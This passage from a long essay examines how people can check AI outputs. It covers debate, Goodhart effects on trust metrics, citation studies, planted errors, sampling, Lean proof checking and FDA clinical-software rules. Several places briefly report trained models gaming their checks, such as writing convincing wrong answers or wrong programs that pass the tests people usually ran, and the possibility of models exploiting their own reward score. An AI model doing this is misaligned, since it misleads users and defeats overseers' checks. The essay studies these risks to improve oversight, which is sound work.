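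A format that helps models judge answers can fail to help people, and vice versa. In Zhu and colleagues' study of competition-style maths, written justifications greatly improved the judgements of language models that had to answer without reasoning first, but not those of undergraduates. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people more reliably than it helped models. Developers would therefore need to test with people as well as models, and test again as training continues.

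The maths problems were also easy enough that most adults could solve them with more time, so the 45-second limit created much of the difficulty. Someone checking a diagnosis may lack the necessary knowledge however much time they have. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying models' outputs either uses verification to train a model or assumes that the checker doesn't make mistakes. Real users make mistakes, and they usually have to check answers from a model that has already been trained.

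The prover-verifier game also depends on known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write checkable solutions on problems with known answers and then do the same on other tasks, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this. Maths training may not be enough. Readers can check a step in a sum using arithmetic they already know, but they may not know enough law to spot a mistake in legal advice, even if the model sets out each step clearly. Clear steps could even make the mistaken advice more convincing, as consistent arguments did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

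A judge can use a critique or a debate without knowing the answer, so these methods may be easier to extend to such tasks. But Elasky and colleagues tested debate only on problems whose answers they could check automatically, and they describe its use in less clear-cut areas as a hypothesis. Developers may not rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols of this kind in production.

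## Does a verification objective avoid the Goodhart problems of trust targets?

Developers need a score to train a model to write checkable answers, and designers need one to compare interfaces. Any such score can become a poor measure once people work to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control.

Trust scores have a Goodhart problem because a designer can raise them with colours and layout. Error discrimination *D* is harder to inflate, but it also has weaknesses, and the measures a company can easily count instead are much worse.

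### How a measure fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. It uses *G* for the goal someone wants to achieve and *M* for the metric they measure. For example, a company might want its chatbot to give good answers (*G*) and measure how much users say they trust it (*M*).

Regressional Goodhart occurs because *M* is *G* plus some noise, so choosing the highest *M* also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If the company tests 50 chatbots and keeps the most trusted one, that chatbot is probably better than average but probably also got lucky with its raters. When quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, the winner's quality is on average half as far above the mean as its score. The company can discount the score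 to allow for this, and its choice still beats picking a chatbot at random.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range where the metric worked. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. In ordinary answers, a confident tone may be a fair sign that the model is reliable on the subject. But if the company trains the model to sound as confident as possible, its tone no longer indicates how reliable it is.

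In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a model trained on ratings may learn to write longer answers that are no more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a regulator required users' trust in each chatbot to match its accuracy, the cheapest way for a company to comply might be to change the chatbot's wording. A model could also exploit its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it tested as too weak for this to be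 likely, but warns that later models might be capable of it.

The damage depends on how large the metric's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case where the metric *M* is the goal *G* plus an error. If the errors follow a normal curve, the law has only a very weak effect. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score means a worse option among the highest-scoring options. For a trust score, an extreme error would be a wrong answer that nearly everyone finds convincing. Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which training raised people's approval but barely changed accuracy, suggest that models can learn to produce such answers.

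### Meeting a trust target with tone

A designer can meet a trust target without telling users anything about a particular output, even if the target is to match trust to accuracy rather than maximise it. Suppose users trust a system at 90% when it is right only 80% of the time. The designer adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, and average trust falls to 80%, which meets the target exactly. But the phrase is as common on correct answers as on wrong ones, so its weight of evidence is ln 1, or zero, and it doesn't help users tell them apart.

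A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. Suppose a system got 20% of its answers wrong, and hedged on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. A hedged answer would then have a 60% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one a 10% chance.

Matching trust to accuracy can even make decisions worse. For example, cautious users of a system that is right 80% of the time might accept 70% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones. They would accept 60% of outputs overall, which is below the 80% target. If a warmer tone then raised the two rates to 84% and 64%, users would meet the target exactly, but *D* would drop from 0.50 to 0.20. If they solve 60% of the cases they reject, as in the first section's example, their correct decisions would fall slightly, from 80 in 100 to about 79.

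### What error discrimination penalises

The user from the first section accepts 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows how two changes to the system affect this user's decisions. One gives the system a more persuasive tone. The other replaces 20 correct answers out of every 100 total with absurd ones that the user always rejects.

| System | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | *D* | Correct decisions per 100 |
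|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 84 |
| More persuasive | 98% | 75% | 93% | 0.23 | 82 |
| With absurd errors | 90% | 20% | 62% | 0.70 | 77 |

A company rewarded for trust would choose the persuasive tone because it leads users to accept more of the system's answers. The tone raises acceptance of wrong outputs much more than acceptance of correct ones, so the company would not choose it if it were rewarded for *D* instead.

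But the last row shows that *D* can be higher for a worse system. The user is no better at spotting the original mistakes, and *D* rises only because the new ones are easy to spot. A developer who trained a model only to increase *D* could unintentionally end up with one that makes more mistakes, and more obvious ones. The developer can prevent this by testing the same set of answers before and after a change to the interface, or by also measuring how many decisions are correct.

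Tone can also raise *D* if users are too sceptical. Suppose a user with the same sensitivity, a *d′* of about 1.53, accepts only 50% of correct outputs and 6% of wrong ones, giving a *D* of 0.44. Reassurance that lowers their standard, without helping them tell good outputs from bad, could raise *D* to 0.56. Under the usual signal detection model, that is the maximum for this user, because *D* falls again if their standard drops further. Reassurance could keep raising average trust until it reached 100%.

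It may seem better to score sensitivity itself, since *d′* is meant to be independent of how readily people accept things. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport security officers. When they told the officers to flag bags more readily, *d′* fell, although the officers hadn't become less able to see weapons. Another measure, *d*ₐ, stayed constant. With *H* as the share of targets people detect and *F* as the share of false alarms, it is

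*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*Z*(*H*) − *s* *Z*(*F*)]

The number *s* allows the two bell curves to have different widths. In baggage screening it is about 0.5 or 0.6, possibly because some weapons are much harder to see than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. AI errors probably also range from blatant to almost invisible, but nobody has shown that the same value of *s* applies to them.

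In the example, the two measures support different conclusions. If a "target" is a wrong output and "detecting" it means rejecting it, the persuasive tone lowers *d′* only from 1.53 to 1.38, which suggests that users mainly became less strict. But with *s* at 0.5, *d*ₐ falls from 1.13 to 0.45, which suggests that they became much worse at telling right from wrong outputs. Two acceptance rates aren't enough to decide between these explanations. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating both measures unless researchers have data on how people perform at several levels of strictness.

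### Counting citations

To calculate any of these scores, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. Companies usually don't know which of their products' answers are wrong, so they may instead count something that seems to correlate with checking, such as the number of citations.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations came either from a web search for the answer's content or, at random, from those for other participants' questions. Even the citations from the search weren't the sources of the answers, because ChatGPT wrote each answer before the search.

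Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining gain of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The experiment is better evidence that plausible links raise trust than that any link does.

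*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that irrelevant citations can win approval. Its dataset contains over 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI search answers to their own question. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to. Votes were associated almost as strongly with the number of irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as with the number of supporting ones (0.285). The data can't show that the citations caused the preference, but training a model on these votes would do little to teach it to favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

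Experts may be harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions, adjusting for the answers' length and content. The researchers, who could look at the sources, were 3.5 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer when its lead in citations was one standard deviation larger. They were slightly more likely to prefer an answer that drew on a wider range of sources.

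In a smaller set of 169 choices, people also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. That is encouraging, but a missing reference is much easier to notice than a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Developers often use language models in place of human judges. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested preferred a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, although the models couldn't open any of the sources.

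Developers already train models to cite sources. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) collected people's views on which of 6,000 sentences should have a citation and trained models to match those views. This could help a model put citations where readers want them, but it doesn't train the model to find pages that support the claims.

### Clicks, time and confidence

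A company could count how often users open sources instead. Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants hovered over a citation to see its web address, which happened for only 9.8% of answers with citations. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% did this at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. A designer could therefore raise this count just by adding links, and some of the extra hovers may have been accidental. Hovering also doesn't show that a user read the page.

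Even this brief check seems to have had some effect. When participants looked at the address of a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers with no citations. But a bad link in one answer didn't lower their trust in later ones.

People who do open sources may still end up further from the truth. In five experiments, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that people who searched the web to evaluate misinformation could become more likely to believe it. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search. The effect of a search presumably depends on what people find, which a count of searches or clicks doesn't record.

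Time spent is even harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whether more is better. Le and colleagues measured efficiency by completion time, so they treated faster decisions as an improvement. A company that wanted to show its users were careful might treat slower decisions as an improvement. A slow page or a badly organised list of sources would slow people down without helping them find mistakes, and a convincing but wrong explanation would speed them up.

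O'Brien and colleagues' survey of researchers suggested that asking users whether they feel able to check an answer is also unreliable. Fok and Weld cite studies in which explanations made people more confident in their decisions, or made the AI seem more useful, without necessarily improving performance. In other studies they cite, simply including an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

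### Planting errors

A more direct test is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many of them people catch. Airports have long done this with baggage screening, because real bombs and guns are too rare to show who is good at finding them. A system adds a pre-recorded image of a threat to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the officer whether they spotted it. At many airports, European rules require officers who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

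The score has to count false alarms as well as catches, as *D* does, because an officer who flagged every bag would catch every threat. The planted threats must also look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 images from their airport's system. The officers judged that 24% had visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems.

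Officers at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats. If they recognised every unrealistic image as a test and so caught it, their catch rate for the realistic ones would be about 82%. The larger danger is that they learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons. The tests may still be worthwhile, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic and officers otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can find a threat.

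A tester who plants errors in an AI's answers would face the same difficulty. An invented reference might look different from the AI's usual ones, so users could learn to notice the format without checking whether the reference exists. The tester can also plant only mistakes that they have thought of or that someone has already caught.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. People miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less willing to say that they have found one. A few planted errors may therefore help keep users alert. But tests with many errors can also make people look better at checking than they are in normal use. In several experiments in earlier sections, 30% to 50% of the AI's outputs were wrong, so people may catch a smaller share of mistakes when a system is usually right.

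### When the system chooses the evidence

Suppose ten good trials have tested a drug, and only three found that it works. An AI says the drug works and cites those three. All three studies exist and support the claim, so the answer gets full marks for citation recall and precision. A careful user who reads them will probably accept the answer, and will be more confident in it than someone who checked nothing.

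An accurate *D* would record this as a failure, because the user accepted a wrong output. But the label has to come from someone who has looked beyond the three studies. If the labelers see only what the AI shows them, they may make the same mistake, which would make the score look good.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how selective explanations can mislead people who know the subject. They asked law students which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. They then built a classifier that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates, and wrote three explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations.

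| What students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Students who would trust it enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation that misled the most students matched the classifier's predictions 98.2% of the time. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. In the extreme case, if two facts always occur together, a rule about one will make the same predictions as a rule about the other. A student who tested the explanation against the classifier's predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

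Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the experiment measured trust in a whole system, not whether people accepted particular predictions, so it doesn't show what would have happened to *D*.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested a remedy by letting six other participants ask for different explanations, such as how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense, because a misleading explanation would have had to stay convincing under questions its designer hadn't chosen. But choosing what to look at may not help if all the evidence comes from the same model, as the deceptive evidence in the house-price experiment did.

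### Easy checks and untested errors

Optimising for checks can also change which answers a system gives. Suppose one method of answering a type of question is right 90% of the time, but users can't check its answers, so they accept them all. Another method is right only 70% of the time, but users can check its answers perfectly, and they solve 60% of the cases they reject. The first method leads to 90 correct decisions in 100, while the second leads to 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 88 and takes users longer. Optimising for *D* would still favour the second method, because its *D* is 1 and the first method's is 0.

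A system might also answer a question that is easier to check than the one the user asked. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe for them might get a list of its approved uses, which they can confirm in seconds but which doesn't answer their question. Research on prover-verifier games measured a similar trade-off, called the legibility tax, in which training for checkable solutions gave up some accuracy. Fok and Weld think that most decisions AI helps with don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is, so a strong preference for checkable answers could affect much of what people want from AI.

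The score can also mislead when nobody tries to game it. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in every 100 answers, 10 on questions that testers can check and 10 on questions they can't. The developer fixes nine of the errors that testers find. Measured errors fall by 90%, but total errors fall only from 20 to 11, and 10 of those 11 are on questions testers can't check. A user who checks the checkable answers and finds almost no mistakes may trust the uncheckable ones more, although they are no better than before.

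This is still an improvement, since nine errors are gone. The result would be worse if training moved errors to the untested questions. Rewarding a model for passing checks doesn't penalize mistakes that no check can reveal, and Wen and colleagues' programming models learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people usually ran.

### The cost of known answers

Measuring *D* takes many more labelled answers than measuring accuracy, particularly when the system is accurate. If experts label 1,000 answers from a system that is right 98% of the time, they can estimate its accuracy to within about one percentage point. But only about 20 answers will be wrong. If users accept eight of the 20, the true share of wrong answers they accept could be from roughly 20% to 60%. Labelling 10,000 answers would narrow this range to about 33% to 47%.

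Better models therefore make *D* harder to measure, which pushes researchers to plant errors despite the problems this causes. In some fields they could wait for the outcome instead. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower has repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. A legal opinion or a summary of a historical debate may never have a clear outcome, and the "known answer" is another expert's judgement.

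### Which problems remain

A defender of trust targets could object that the examples compare a crude average with a score for individual outputs, when a trust target can also apply to each output. Researchers could ask users how likely each answer is to be correct and calculate a Brier score. In the hedging example, users who give every answer an 80% chance of being right score 0.16. Blanket reassurance that makes them 95% confident in everything would no longer help, because it worsens the score to 0.18. Teaching them what the informative hedge means improves it to 0.12.

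This is a good reply, and it shows that the main weakness of ordinary trust targets is their reliance on average trust. But as with the confidence scores in the first section, the improvement came without anyone checking an answer. A score for each output also requires known answers, so it loses the main practical advantage of a trust survey, that anyone can run one.

The best argument for a verification objective is that users can check answers against evidence the system doesn't control. A chatbot can choose its tone, explanation and citations, but it can't change the figures in an official table. To mislead someone who consults the table, it has to make a mistake they won't notice or keep them from looking at the right row. This protection only works if the user, or someone acting for them, can choose what to examine. If the system supplies both the answer and all the evidence, a verification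 objective can reward persuasion much as a trust target does.

Scoring *D* with independent labels removes most of the incentive for blanket hedging or reassurance, though these can still bring limited gains when users are too strict or too lenient. It also reduces the incentive to make particular wrong answers convincing, but only on questions like those in the test. The remaining problems are in the choice of evidence and questions, and in the labeling. This is probably an improvement on targeting trust, because an auditor can look for a missing study or test a neglected topic, while a survey of average trust wouldn't reveal either gap.

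Manheim and Garrabrant point out that Goodhart effects depend on how heavily the proxy is optimised. *D* should therefore be more reliable as an occasional audit than as a constant training reward. An audit could use new questions each time, let the auditors find their own evidence, and report the system's accuracy and users' correct decisions alongside *D*. A developer who fixed problems after every audit would still be optimising for *D*, but more slowly than a training process that adjusts a model to the same score thousands of times.

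## What can be done when the user cannot check?

Most of the designs so far assume that a user who tries to check an answer has some chance of succeeding. But users may have too little time, too little expertise or no access to the evidence, or the answer may be something nobody can know when the decision is due. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert may have only minutes to act. Most patients can't read their own brain scans. A loan applicant can't see the records of past borrowers that the bank's model learned from. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant can't know whether that person will reoffend, even with more time, training or data.

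Designers can often give users full access to the evidence, because they only need to show a document they already have. They can't do this when the evidence is private or secret. In October 2026, OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis, but it didn't release the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, no interface can help anyone else check it.

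Better design can only partly make up for a user's lack of time or expertise. A highlighted path makes a maze quicker to check, but no design helps if the decision is due before the user could finish even the shortest useful check. Recognising a good solution usually takes less knowledge than finding one, but it always takes some. A patient who doesn't know what a tumour looks like gains little from a highlighted area on a scan.

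No design can let a user check a prediction against an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The judge can confirm that the defendant's criminal record is accurate and make the best decision given what she knows, which is the standard for strategy-graded reliance, but she can't verify the prediction of whether he will reoffend. Even the outcome may not show whether the prediction was right. If a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending and he does reoffend, the estimate may still have been correct, because a correct 30% estimate means that about 30 in 100 such defendants will reoffend.

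An estimate that 30% of defendants would reoffend if released can be tested only against results for a large group. Those results leave out jailed defendants, just as a bank's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused. If judges release the defendants who seem safest in court, fewer than 30% of those released may reoffend even though the estimate was right for the whole group.

### Checking a sample

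When users can't check every output, an expert with more time and better access can check some of them in advance. If a system's error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

An expert who checks 300 outputs and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would be correct only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher error rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. When *n* outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

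Sampling takes little time per output when many people use the system. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours, which is less than two seconds per output if the system then produces 100,000 outputs.

But the result only helps users judge how far to trust the system's outputs in general, not whether the next output is one of the wrong ones. It can therefore improve their estimate of the reliability *r* without raising their error discrimination *D*. Suppose 0.5% of the questions people ask a medical chatbot are about one rare drug interaction, and the chatbot gets them all wrong. A random sample of 300 answers has a 22% chance of including none of these, in which case the chatbot could pass the test even though everyone who asks about the interaction gets a wrong answer.

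Experts could find this problem by sampling answers about drug interactions separately, but they would have to think of that category first. They would also need about 300 correct answers in each category to get the same 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that the checker never misses an error. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the limit after 300 apparently correct outputs is about 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that later outputs come from the same system and answer the same mix of questions, so a new version of the model requires a new sample.

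### Sending doubtful cases to people

People can also check only the outputs that the AI has low confidence in, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. This saves time but works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and experts have time to review the 200 it is least confident about. Assume the experts correct every error in those 200. The table shows how the result changes with the number of errors among the reviewed answers.

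| Where the errors are | Errors the experts correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in low-confidence answers | 70 | 30 |
| Spread evenly | 20 | 80 |
| Mostly in high-confidence answers | 5 | 95 |

In the last row, the experts would do better to choose 200 answers at random. This could happen if the AI had learned a common misconception and so was confident whenever it repeated the mistake.

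Confidence scores that match accuracy on average may still not help the experts choose which answers to review. If an AI is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90%, the scores are no more useful for this than a warning on every answer.

The experts can test the scores by spending some of their time checking random high-confidence answers. With the errors in the table's first row, 50 of these answers would contain about two errors on average, and with those in the last row, about six. The experts would then have time to review 50 fewer doubtful answers.

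Selective review also needs a reviewer who can check what the user couldn't. A specialist may be able to check a diagnosis for a patient, but if a court sends a doubtful prediction about reoffending to a second judge, that judge can only make another prediction.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can take over much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a program called the kernel checks every step of each proof. A user who doesn't understand a proof can still learn that the theorem follows from the stated assumptions.

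This question became important on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Few people have the expertise to check even one of the manuscripts. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had noted that the correctness of an earlier set of proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

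About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code could contain errors. The company withdrew three of those manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that it revised fourteen others.

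A Lean proof can be an extremely good certificate. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but a mathematician who knows Lean only has to read a few lines to see what it proves. Running the check may still require expensive equipment. The Xena post's author ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

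Someone must still check that the statement in Lean matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would catch this mistake by rejecting any attempted proof, but it can't catch a statement that is true but too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded range reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is one point where the function is at least as high as everywhere else. A careless translation might be that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, because the second point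 can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the user might think the computer had verified the real theorem.

Some mismatches are easier to see. Xena estimates that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result, so assuming that it did would be the reader's mistake.

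Comparator, a program in Lean's package index Reservoir, checks whether an AI's proof establishes a given statement using only permitted assumptions. A person supplies the list of assumptions and a file containing the statement. The check stops the AI from quietly changing the theorem, but the person still has to write the right statement.

Checking the definitions behind a formal statement can be a lot of work. When the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones.

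AI can help compare a Lean statement with the original. In the system described in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), one AI agent translates the Lean statement back into plain English without seeing any comments in the code, and another compares the translation with the original. The system combines this with other tests because no single test is enough. But the user then has to trust an AI's reading of the theorem, which is the kind of judgement that Lean was meant to make unnecessary. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists several files that Lean accepted although they didn't contain the intended theorem, including an empty one, and concludes that some human checking is unavoidable.

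### What a checked theorem leaves unchecked

Even if the theorem is right, the written proof may be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It also released a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof differs from the written one. For example, one written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker.

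They show how this can happen with a simpler problem, a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The Lean code shows that the claim is true, but a student who took it as confirmation of the original argument would learn the wrong factors.

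Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true may therefore have what they need. But mathematicians often reuse the intermediate steps of a proof, and the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the steps in the paper are correct.

Some mathematicians think computer checking doesn't serve the purpose of a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They think publishing hundreds of unreadable proofs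 at once will use up the limited attention this requires.

Their argument is stronger about understanding than about truth. Human reviewers can also fail to reach a verdict on a very long proof. After years of work, referees couldn't certify all of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. This led him to look for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Lean also lets mathematicians focus their limited attention on statements and definitions instead of on every step of a proof.

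Few fields outside mathematics have anything like Lean, which checks proofs by computer. A computer can check whether a conclusion about a patient follows from stated facts and rules, but not whether the patient's symptoms were recorded correctly or whether the rules describe the disease.

### The US rule on clinical software

In medicine, US law treats a professional's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. Software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

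1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

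FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can use other methods that satisfy the law.

To allow independent review, FDA recommends that companies state who the software is for, which patients it covers, and what information it uses about each patient, including how to obtain that information and how good it needs to be. Companies should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works and how they developed and tested it. Clinicians need enough detail about the data the companies used to judge whether it represents their own patients, and clinical study results to judge how well the software might perform. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and warn of any missing or unexpected data. FDA wants the most important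 information to be prominent, with further detail available, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

In two of its examples, clinicians don't get enough information to check the software's recommendations. The first program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The company describes the software's purpose and overall performance, but not exactly which patient information it uses or which factors most influenced a recommendation. It also doesn't say enough about the data to show whether the results apply to other patients. The second program ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies, but doesn't give clinicians the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. In both cases, the clinicians have enough time and training, and the company could make checking possible by giving them more information.

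Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition this way. FDA says that a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive task. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when people must act urgently. An alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device, however well the company explains it.

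The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The National Law Review points out that the term could cover many situations in health care.

Two examples suggest which software FDA would regulate. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. In both cases, the clinician can judge whether the evidence justifies the prediction but can't know whether it is correct, so "independent review" in this rule requires less than verification.

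The exemption also excludes some tools that clinicians could check. Software that analyses a picture of a skin lesion counts as a device even if it shows a dermatologist all its evidence, so Miller's evaluative AI tool wouldn't qualify. Software for patients doesn't qualify either, however much they know about their condition.

A more serious weakness is that the rule concerns what software enables clinicians to do, not what they actually do. A company could supply every study and still have users who never open one. FDA says developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to measure whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations. A test of that would be better evidence of independent review than a longer document.

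When clinicians can't check the basis for software's advice themselves, FDA oversight can replace some of that checking. FDA can require evidence before a company sells the product, and its experts have more time than a doctor treating a stroke. But they evaluate the product as a whole, not its advice about each patient. FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, so an expert may not have reviewed software that counts as a device.

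### Depending on experts

People relied on checks they couldn't do themselves long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else does. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work, and some wouldn't have known how the others reached a particular number. If people could know only what they had verified themselves, none of the authors would know their own result. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself.

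In a passage quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that once people learn what an authority on a subject believes, they should stop using their own reasoning as evidence about it. This would be bad advice for most AI users, because even a user who can't confirm an answer can sometimes see that it is wrong. Following it, someone who noticed that a chatbot's own population figures contradicted its answer about Brazil would have to ignore the contradiction.

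Hardwig's argument also leaves people with the problem of deciding whom to trust, especially when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that the experts make for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including their qualifications
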